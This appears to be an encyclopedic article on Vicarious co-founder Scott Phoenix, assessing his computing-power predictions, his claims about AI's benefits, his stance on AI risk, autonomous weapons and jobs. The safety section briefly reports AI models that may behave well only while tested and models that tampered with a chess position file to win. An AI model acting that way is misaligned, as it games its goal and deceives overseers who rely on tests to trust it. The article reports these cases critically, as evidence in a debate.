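Phoenix told the World Economic Forum that a human brain has about a thousand times as many neurons as a frog's. He said evolution took about 250 million years to produce that increase in processing power, while "our computers improve a thousand times every 10 years or so". That rate is equivalent to doubling about every year.

The fastest supercomputers had already fallen behind it. They passed 10¹² operations per second in 1997, 10¹⁵ in 2008 and 10¹⁸ in 2022, so the first thousandfold increase took 11 years and the next took 14. Researchers had pursued the last mark, known as the exascale barrier, for more than a decade, according to TechRadar's *I confess, I'm scared of the next generation of supercomputers*. The futurist David Houle put the peak speed of an earlier record-holder, IBM's Blue Gene/L, at about 360 trillion operations per second. El Capitan,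 which took the record in 2024, has a peak speed nearly 8,000 times higher. Blue Gene/L had reached its full size in 2005, so peak speed grew roughly a hundredfold per decade.

Phoenix's figure fits AI chips better. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, reported in 2023 that single chips had become about a thousand times faster at running neural networks in ten years. He attributed a factor of 16 in that gain to less precise number formats. Neural networks tolerate rounding errors that would ruin many scientific simulations, so that part of the gain was real for AI but not for computing in general.

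Even a reliable thousandfold increase in computing power would not by itself raise a machine's intelligence from a frog's level to a human's. An elephant has about three times as many neurons as a human, but most of them are in a part of the brain that helps coordinate movement. Phoenix accepted that hardware was only a prerequisite, and said reproducing the function of the neocortex was "the more challenging task".

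### The 2016 prediction in numbers

About 7.4 billion people were alive in 2016. The trade site Novus Light puts the human neocortex at 16 billion neurons. Multiplying the two gives 1.2 × 10²⁰, so Phoenix was predicting a computer that could do about 120 quintillion operations per second by 2031.

Whether such a computer already exists depends on how precisely it must calculate. Supercomputer rankings use 64-bit numbers, which are accurate to about 16 digits. AI developers mostly use formats of 16 bits or fewer, which let the same chip do many more operations.

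| System | Number format | Operations per second | Compared with 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan, the fastest ranked supercomputer at the end of 2025 | 64-bit | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ | 1.5% |
| 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, the size of xAI's Colossus cluster in 2024 | 16-bit | 1.0 × 10²⁰ | 83% |
| 500,000 Nvidia B200 chips, about the size of the largest AI data centres in 2026 | 64-bit | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 17% |
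| The same 500,000 chips | 16-bit | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 10 times |

These figures are rough, and those for the Nvidia chips are theoretical peaks. Training a large model typically uses less than half of the peak, but even then the 500,000 chips would pass the mark at 16-bit precision. The answer also depends on counting a whole data centre as one computer, which seems fair if its chips work together on one model but less fair if they serve millions of separate users. Phoenix's prediction came true about five years early by the standards of AI, but it will probably fail by those of the supercomputer rankings, because a successor to El Capitan would need to be about 65 times faster within six years.

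The comparison with everyone's neurons means less than it seems to, because it compares operations per second with a number of cells. It would measure brainpower only if one operation per second could do the work of a neuron. That is doubtful because a neuron sends signals through thousands of connections each time it fires, even though Novus Light reports that a neocortical neuron fires on average only once every six seconds.

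Estimates of the whole brain's computing power vary widely. For a report by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, the researcher Joe Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and judged that 10¹⁵ operations per second would more likely than not be enough to match a human brain. On that estimate, Phoenix's computer would equal about 120,000 people instead of 7.4 billion. The machine learning researcher Tim Dettmers (2015) pointed out that proteins inside neurons process information even when the cells do not fire. He estimated around 10²¹ operations per second, so the same computer would equal about an eighth of one person.

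AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* instead measures how fast information moves between the parts of a system. It estimates that the brain outperforms the supercomputers of the time by no more than a factor of ten. AI Impacts expected brain-level performance to cost less than $100 an hour within seven to fourteen years, but called this highly uncertain. Most of these estimates make Phoenix's underlying point plausible, that hardware would soon stop being the main obstacle, but none supports the image of a computer that outthinks humanity.

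### The "last invention"

Phoenix used the phrase for years, and This Week in Startups put it in the title of a clip from its 2016 interview with him. The idea goes back to a 1965 paper in which Good called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

In Good's version, the machine far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, including designing better machines, so it sets off what he called an "intelligence explosion". Phoenix claimed the same result for a machine that is only as intelligent as a person. Good also added the condition that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control, which Phoenix omitted from his short form of the argument.

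The computer scientist Ralph Merkle had also relied on sheer quantity of thought around 1990. In *Brain limits*, he imagined a desktop computer that did 10²⁵ elementary operations per second and, with the right software, had the abilities of between a billion and a trillion people. One such machine could then solve any problem that humanity could solve if everyone gave it their full attention.

Phoenix's argument assumes that human-level AI can do research. This is true by definition if "human-level" means able to do whatever people do, as well as an expert rather than an average adult. He asked Freethink's audience to picture a cancer researcher who had read every article about cancer and the human body. Large language models have since been trained on most of that literature, far more than any oncologist could read, and they have also produced original results.

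He then claimed that even an AI no smarter than a person would think "30,000 years worth of thoughts for every second that passes". A year has about 32 million seconds, so he was describing a speed-up of nearly a trillion times. No single train of thought could run that fast, because light travels only 0.3 millimetres in a trillionth of a second. The machine would have to finish a second's worth of human thought before a signal could cross one of its chips.

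Comparing components gives a more defensible figure. A neuron takes about a millisecond to fire, while a chip completes a billion or more steps per second, which suggests a speed-up of at most about a million. That would still give about 12 days of thought per second. Language models in 2026 fall far short of this, commonly writing tens or hundreds of words per second, while a person speaks two or three.

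Phoenix may have been thinking of many copies of an AI working at once. A trillion copies at human speed would indeed produce 30,000 years of thought each second. By Carlsmith's estimate, they would need 10²⁷ operations per second, almost a million times the 16-bit capacity of the largest data centre in the table.

Phoenix's argument holds under more modest assumptions. The world has roughly nine million full-time researchers. A million copies of a good researcher, each working ten times as fast as a person and never sleeping, would more than double that workforce.

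### Cancer, fusion and space travel in "hours or days"

Phoenix's conclusion is much harder to defend. In Freethink's *Meet the startup developing human-level artificial intelligence*, he said that AI could help people cure cancer, invent fusion power and make space travel cheap "in hours or days". Physical processes take up most of the time in such projects. Human cancer cells in a dish divide about once a day, so an experiment that lasts "hours or days" covers a few divisions at most. A trial that measures five-year survival takes at least five years, however quickly the researchers think.

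Phoenix knew that a cure for cancer would require experiments. He said that a cancer researcher forms a mental model of the disease, tries treatments on cancer cells and updates the model with the results. To reduce the delay, he proposed running the experiments in parallel, "with 800,000 robotic arms, in a giant warehouse".

This is a good answer for experiments that don't depend on each other. If researchers want to test 1,000 drugs and each test takes a month, testing them one at a time would take 83 years, while the warehouse would finish in a month. But if the work needs 12 rounds, and the results of each round determine what to try next, it takes a year with any number of arms. Better thinking can lead to better experiments and fewer rounds, so the gain could still be very large, reducing decades to years. Trials in patients would still have to follow.

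A stronger reply, which Phoenix did not make in these interviews, is that AI can sometimes predict a result accurately enough to make the experiment unnecessary. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, each of which could take a biologist months or years to work out in a laboratory. But it learned from about 170,000 structures that biologists had determined by experiment over several decades. Nobody has a comparable collection of results for how patients respond to untried drugs.

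Progress in fusion and space travel also depends on building and testing hardware. An AI might design a good reactor quickly, but someone would still have to build it and test whether its walls survive years of neutron bombardment. ITER, the international fusion reactor in France, has been under construction since 2010 and is scheduled to begin research operations in 2034. SpaceX crashed several boosters while learning to land and reuse them, which made launches much cheaper without human-level AI.

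Phoenix did say that AI would "help us solve" these problems. If he meant only that it would find the idea behind a solution, "hours or days" is less far-fetched. Mathematics is the fairest test of that reading because a proof needs no laboratory, and by late 2026 AI had found some long-sought proofs within days. But cancer remained uncured, and no fusion plant was supplying electricity to a grid. This suggests that readily available expert thought is as valuable as Phoenix believed, but that he was wrong to treat a shortage of it as the only obstacle.

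### Robots within reach

By April 2018 Phoenix sounded more modest. He told PBS that AGI would be "a brain in a box" that could in theory solve any problem humans could solve, "if one day we're able to invent this thing". He was more excited to talk about what was "actually within reach", above all robotics. This change of emphasis also suited Vicarious, which was preparing to sell robots at the time.

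Phoenix also said that everything people do is limited by how few of them there are, how slowly they work and how hard it is to coordinate them. This is a better argument than his cancer example because it accounts for physical labour, which that example mostly ignores. He added that motors, cameras and plastics were already cheap, and that robots were rare because no AI could control them well enough. He acknowledged that robots would not be able to handle work that differs from building to building in the near term.

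He told Mangalindan that AI could help to clean up the Fukushima nuclear plant, treat Ebola patients and build infrastructure on Mars, all of which are dangerous jobs for people. This was still far off at Fukushima in November 2024, when the plant's operator used a remote-controlled device to retrieve its first sample of melted fuel. The sample weighed less than a gram, out of an estimated 880 tonnes.

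Vicarious later promised on its home page that robots would be as commonplace as mobile phones "in fifteen years". It also called AGI the "finish line" but gave no date for it. The robot forecast has about a decade left. Factories worldwide had fewer than five million industrial robots in 2024, while billions of people own a phone, so the number of robots would have to grow about a thousandfold for the forecast to come true.

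Since leaving robotics, Phoenix has continued to make large predictions without dates. At the 2026 TED conference in Vancouver, he said that humans and AI would soon merge and called this "the next major transition", according to a report carried by the Center for Genetics and Society (2026). He expects people to resist brain chips at first, as many resisted smartphones, and then to accept them because the advantages will be "hard to compete with". So far, surgeons have implanted such chips mainly in small trials with severely paralysed patients, who have much more to gain from them than most people do.

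## Risk, safety and jobs

Elon Musk said he invested in Vicarious because he thought AI might be dangerous. In June 2014 he told CNBC that he liked to "keep an eye on what's going on with artificial intelligence" and wasn't seeking a return, according to Consumerist's *Elon Musk Cites ‘Terminator’ As A Reason To “Keep An Eye On* (2014). He cited the *Terminator* films, admitted he didn't know what he could do about the danger, and said AI would chase people even to Mars.

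Vicarious told the public so little that owning shares may have been a sensible way to learn more. But Musk was one of many investors, and his stake gave him little control over the company's research. In December 2015 he helped found the AI laboratory OpenAI.

Musk had also written that the leading AI companies were taking "great steps to ensure safety". In January 2015, Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* tested this claim by asking Vicarious what time and resources it devoted to guarding against superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human across nearly all intellectual tasks. Phoenix answered for the company, and the magazine's writer concluded that Vicarious "isn't doing anything about superintelligence" and that it was "simply not on their radar". The article also displays the line "Artificial superintelligence isn't something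 that will be created suddenly or by accident", which probably came from Phoenix, who said almost the same thing that August.

The writer's summary was a little too harsh, because both founders had signed an open letter on AI safety earlier that month. But signing a letter takes almost no time or money, which is what the question had been about.

### The argument from slow progress

Phoenix was calm about the risks of AI mainly because, as he told the World Economic Forum, great things are never created suddenly, so AI would not surprise its builders. His wording is close to a line by the Stoic philosopher Epictetus. Phoenix said tales of AI rapidly becoming self-aware were "just stories" for now, since researchers still had to work out the fundamentals. He told ZDNet that AI might need more safety work "at some time in the future".

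Phoenix also thought people had panicked about new technologies before. He said there had been scare stories about nanotechnology and DNA sequencing, and that early steam engines inspired tales of machines coming to life and taking over towns. These examples help explain why people might fear a harmless technology, but they aren't evidence that AI is harmless. Phoenix acknowledged that some technologies, including nuclear power, have real dangers, and said developers must test a new technology as they build it to make sure "it behaves as you expect it to".

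That is good advice for most machines, but an AI system clever enough to recognise a test may behave well until the test is over, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom had pointed out in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. By 2025 AI developers were reporting that their models often recognised tests. Phoenix's approach can still work if the early systems are too simple to hide anything and developers learn from them what to look for, which is another reason why it depends on slow progress.

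Phoenix compared studying AI risk to studying asteroids and deadly viruses. He was glad that scientists did it, but he didn't think AI deserved the "frequency and fervour of concern" it was attracting. This was a fair criticism of the headlines, but much less so of the funding. NASA spent about $40 million in 2014 on finding and tracking asteroids, four times the $10 million that Musk gave for research on keeping AI beneficial.

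The risks also differed in likelihood. An asteroid impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs happens roughly once in 100 million years, or about a one-in-a-million chance per century. In the survey by Müller and Bostrom, experts put the chance that high-level machine intelligence would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity at about one in three. Such guesses are unreliable, but they would have to be too high by an enormous factor for asteroids to be the greater risk. Viruses were a better comparison. In the PBS programme that featured Phoenix in 2018, the year before Covid-19 appeared, Bill Gates named a pandemic as his nightmare and declined to put AGI in the same category.

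### How much warning is enough

Critics doubted that slow progress would leave enough time. The physicist Max Tegmark said that if it takes 20 years to work out how to keep AI beneficial, the work should start today. His remark appears in The Film Collaborative's dialogue list for *Do You Trust This Computer?* (2018), a documentary that also features Phoenix.

Phoenix's best reply would be that nobody can test safeguards for a machine that doesn't exist, so early effort may go into the wrong design. This has some merit, since much of the safety theory of 2015 dealt with idealised agents pursuing a fixed goal, and the systems that came next were language models. But some early work proved useful. Paul Christiano, who was a graduate student when he signed the same open letter as Phoenix, led a 2017 project that trained neural networks on people's judgements of their behaviour. Five years later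 OpenAI used a version of that method to make ChatGPT helpful and fairly well behaved.

Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, argued in the film that experts also misjudge how close a breakthrough is. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms. Leo Szilard read this the next morning and soon worked out how a chain reaction could do it. One such case is weak evidence, since many predicted breakthroughs, especially in AI, have come decades late. But Phoenix's favourite example also supports Russell's point. Wilbur Wright recalled in 1908 that he had told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for 50 years, though the two of them flew in 1903.

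Many others shared Phoenix's calm about AI in 2015. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, complained in Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity* that the real worry in his field was fear-mongering. He later became one of the most alarmed people in AI. By January 2026, his own research had made him more optimistic again "by a big margin", according to *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix* (Goldman, 2026). This optimism is more reassuring than much of the calm in 2015, because it is based on a possible solution rather than on the problem seeming far away.

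Dileep George held the same view as Phoenix. He told Popular Science that the field was "a long way away" from anything that should concern the public. George (2016) predicted in *Artificial Intelligence Is Going to Make the World ‘Thrive’* that researchers would share each step towards human-level AI because the steps would be interesting and commercially valuable. But the leading companies now keep most details of their models secret because those details are commercially valuable.

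George also argued that a robot clever enough to dry up the world's oceans would almost certainly be clever enough to understand why that was a problem. But the robot could understand the problem and dry them up anyway. In 2025 the research group Palisade asked several AI models to beat a much stronger chess program, and some of them tampered with the file that stored the position instead of playing on.

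### Slow before, fast after

Phoenix told Freethink that human-level AI could help to solve problems like fusion power "in hours or days", which is hard to reconcile with his calm. Both positions could hold if progress is slow until human-level AI exists and extremely fast afterwards.

In that case, though, the argument from slow progress fails for the systems where it matters most. Developers who test as they go might have only days to study the first system more capable than themselves, after years of studying less capable ones. AI research would also be among the first fields to speed up, since most of its experiments run on computers.

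Phoenix had good reason to drop his "hours or days" claim, because physical experiments take time. Dropping it would have made his view of the danger more consistent and his view of the benefits more modest.

### What he signed

Phoenix and his co-founder George both signed *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from the Cambridge research centre CSER, dates the letter to 11 January and counts just over 70 signatories at that point. Nearly 7,000 people had signed by the time *AI Magazine* reprinted the letter. The reprint lists the earliest signatories in order of signing, with Phoenix tenth, directly after George.

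Musk, Bengio and Yann LeCun could all sign too because the letter's requests were so modest. The signatories called for more research on making AI systems reliable and beneficial, and wrote that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They did not propose any limits on building AI or describe it as a threat to human survival. George wrote that Vicarious had contributed to the letter and its attached research agenda, which ranged from the law on self-driving cars to software verification.

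The letter conflicts with Phoenix's interviews on one point, the timing of safety research. Its signatories called this research "both important and timely" and said that people could pursue specific projects "today". Phoenix told ZDNet that the time to put more effort into safety might come later.

In 2017 a conference at Asilomar in California produced a more demanding text, the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017). It is unclear whether Phoenix signed it. Under the 23 principles, AI developers should:

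- cooperate so that competition doesn't lead them to cut corners on safety;
- avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI;
- put systems that can improve or copy themselves under strict controls;
- plan for catastrophic risks with an effort that matches their expected impact.

Phoenix publicly agreed with some of the other principles, such as sharing the benefits of AI widely. The principle of matching effort to impact would have been awkward for him, because he expected AI to change the world more than the car or the telephone had, and that belief is a reason to single out its risks.

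### Weapons and regulation

Phoenix was much more worried about weapons. In April 2018, PBS's presenters asked him whether there were things people could do but shouldn't. He called it an easy question and named autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. He said he wouldn't let even a drone armed with a bow and arrow fly around by itself, and he wanted laws against such weapons.

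His reason was that all software has bugs. If an enemy finds one, "your army becomes someone else's army", and the captured drones will probably kill people who have done nothing wrong. When one of the presenters suggested that armies could plan for such weaknesses, Phoenix said they couldn't.

Other campaigners mostly had different reasons. The Future of Life Institute's 2015 letter on the subject warned of an arms race and called for a ban on offensive weapons "beyond meaningful human control". Russell feared that one person could use them to attack huge numbers of people. Both arguments are about weapons that work as intended, whereas Phoenix's is about weapons that don't. His is therefore more useful for persuading generals, who may like the idea of winning an arms race but will not want to lose control of their own forces.

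The argument also applies more widely than he intended. Hackers can take over a remotely piloted drone too, so it counts against any armed machine that takes orders through software. A human pilot helps only if the enemy can't block the pilot's control. Phoenix told the same programme that robots would one day be "more common than cell phones", and a bug in millions of household robots would be a serious problem even if none were armed. If nobody can plan for vulnerability, testing AI as it develops can't be enough either.

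In July 2018 more than 2,400 people pledged not to take part in making or using lethal autonomous weapons. They said that strong international laws were absent at the time (Fortune, 2018). In 2023 the UN secretary-general was still asking governments to agree on a binding ban by 2026.

Asked whether governments should regulate AI, and AGI in particular, Phoenix said "absolutely". He compared AI to fire, which can cook food or burn people, and called for good standards and agreements about "abuses of technology", giving autonomous weapons as his only example. In that answer, he did not say whether governments should inspect or license the companies that build AI, including his own.

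Phoenix's point that a machine need not be angry or vengeful is a fair answer to *Terminator*, but most critics feared that a machine could do harm without anger. Musk said in the documentary that an AI might destroy humanity the way road builders destroy an anthill, with "no hard feelings". Russell warned that a machine told to cure cancer might do it in a way that conflicts with other things people care about.

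Phoenix speaks twice in the film, neither time about danger. He says that Google's algorithms come largely from the 1980s and learn only the difference between a 1 and a 2, and that IBM's Watson doesn't know that water makes things wet. This could reassure viewers, since such systems seem too limited to threaten anyone, but the screenwriter Jonathan Nolan later says that AI "won't have to actually be that smart" to do great damage, giving the example of the software that selects posts for Facebook users.

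### Jobs and the bank tellers

High wrote in the introduction to his 2016 interview that Phoenix discussed how AI "may replace more jobs than it creates" and new economic and social arrangements to ease the change. Metis Strategy's *Scott Phoenix, Co-Founder of Vicarious* (2016), the page for the audio version, lists the same topics. The wording is the interviewer's, so it is better evidence of what they discussed than of how firmly Phoenix held these views. At about the same time, George explicitly backed government schemes to soften the loss of jobs in manufacturing and transport.

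Two years later, Phoenix sounded more hopeful. When a PBS presenter asked whether he wanted robots to take her job, he said yes, and that the future of work needed a much bigger conversation. He also said that for 3,000 years people had built "contraptions" that let one person do the work of five, and that there were now more people, living better and doing more kinds of jobs, than ever before.

His main example was the cash machine. He said everyone expected it to eliminate bank tellers' jobs, but it took over the unprofitable work of deposits and withdrawals and left people to sell mortgages and credit cards. Branches became more profitable, so banks opened more of them, and there were now "way more bank tellers" than ever.

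This had been broadly true but was out of date by 2018. The economist James Bessen, who made the example well known, found that the average number of tellers in an American city branch fell from about 20 in 1988 to 13 in 2004, while the number of city branches rose by more than 40%. Then customers began to bank online and by phone. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 600,000 tellers in 2008, 500,000 in 2016 and 350,000 in 2023. The number of branches had also been falling for almost ten years when Phoenix said there were more than ever.

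The full history of bank tellers is less comforting than the half Phoenix told. A machine that does part of a job can make the rest more valuable, as the cash machine did, but online banking then removed the reason to visit a branch. Railways similarly increased the demand for horses, because goods still had to reach the station, until lorries and tractors did the whole job. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960.

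AGI as Phoenix defined it, a machine with all the abilities of an adult, could do the whole job, including selling the mortgages, and any new work people moved into. His example fits the robots that Vicarious was about to sell much better than it fits the company's long-term goal. This may reconcile his two interviews, since in 2018 he was talking about near-term AI, which he called "much more incremental" and "much more narrow" than people imagined.

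He was weaker on how to help those who lose out. The presenters asked him twice, the second time about a worker in her mid-40s whose job had disappeared and who couldn't retrain. He answered that there was a lot of work robots couldn't do and that people would become more important over time. To his credit, he said that his optimism might be wrong and that he didn't know what would happen. In keeping with the company's stated preference for social good over returns, he also promised that the benefits would be widely shared "if I have anything to do with it", though this was no longer up to him after the company was sold to Alphabet.

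### Since the sale

Phoenix has publicly disagreed with Elon Musk, one of his investors. The chapter list of his podcast with The Sunday Times includes "why Elon Musk is wrong", "the danger of bias" and "what society looks like when AI takes over". These are the podcast's headings, and they show only that Phoenix disagreed with Musk and was willing to discuss AI's risks.

Since Phoenix joined the venture firm Fifty Years, most of the published statements about his aims have come from the firm. When Fifty Years announced his appointment, it wrote that he wanted to fight the "ugly inertia dragging the world towards dystopia and despondency" and would help people start companies. It listed clean energy and an end to ageing among the things AI should bring, and did not mention the risks of AI.

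He has since given a talk billed as being for people who want to work on AI safety. According to the Aligned AI Future Series' *Building An Aligned AI Future*, the world needs more founders who will build "safe and aligned" AI, meaning AI that does what people want. The page also advertises a free Fifty Years programme that helps AI researchers start companies. Its mentors include Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and long-standing funder of AI safety work.

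The talk may have had little to do with safety. Its page lists the same four topics, word for word, as the page for Fifty Years' *What to Build*, a talk at Stanford for founders in general. The topics are what will gain value on the way to AGI, the physical bottlenecks, how to find an idea worth ten years' work, and why most AI start-ups are building the wrong thing. Both pages use the phrase "as we race toward AGI". Phoenix's hosts were now using the approach of AGI to attract an audience, whereas in 2015 he had considered AGI too distant to need much safety work.

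Phoenix's view on merging with AI has ended up close to that of Musk, who said in the 2018 film that people would have to "either merge with AI or be left behind". Musk presented merging as a defence against AI, while Phoenix based his 2026 TED prediction on the advantages of merging.
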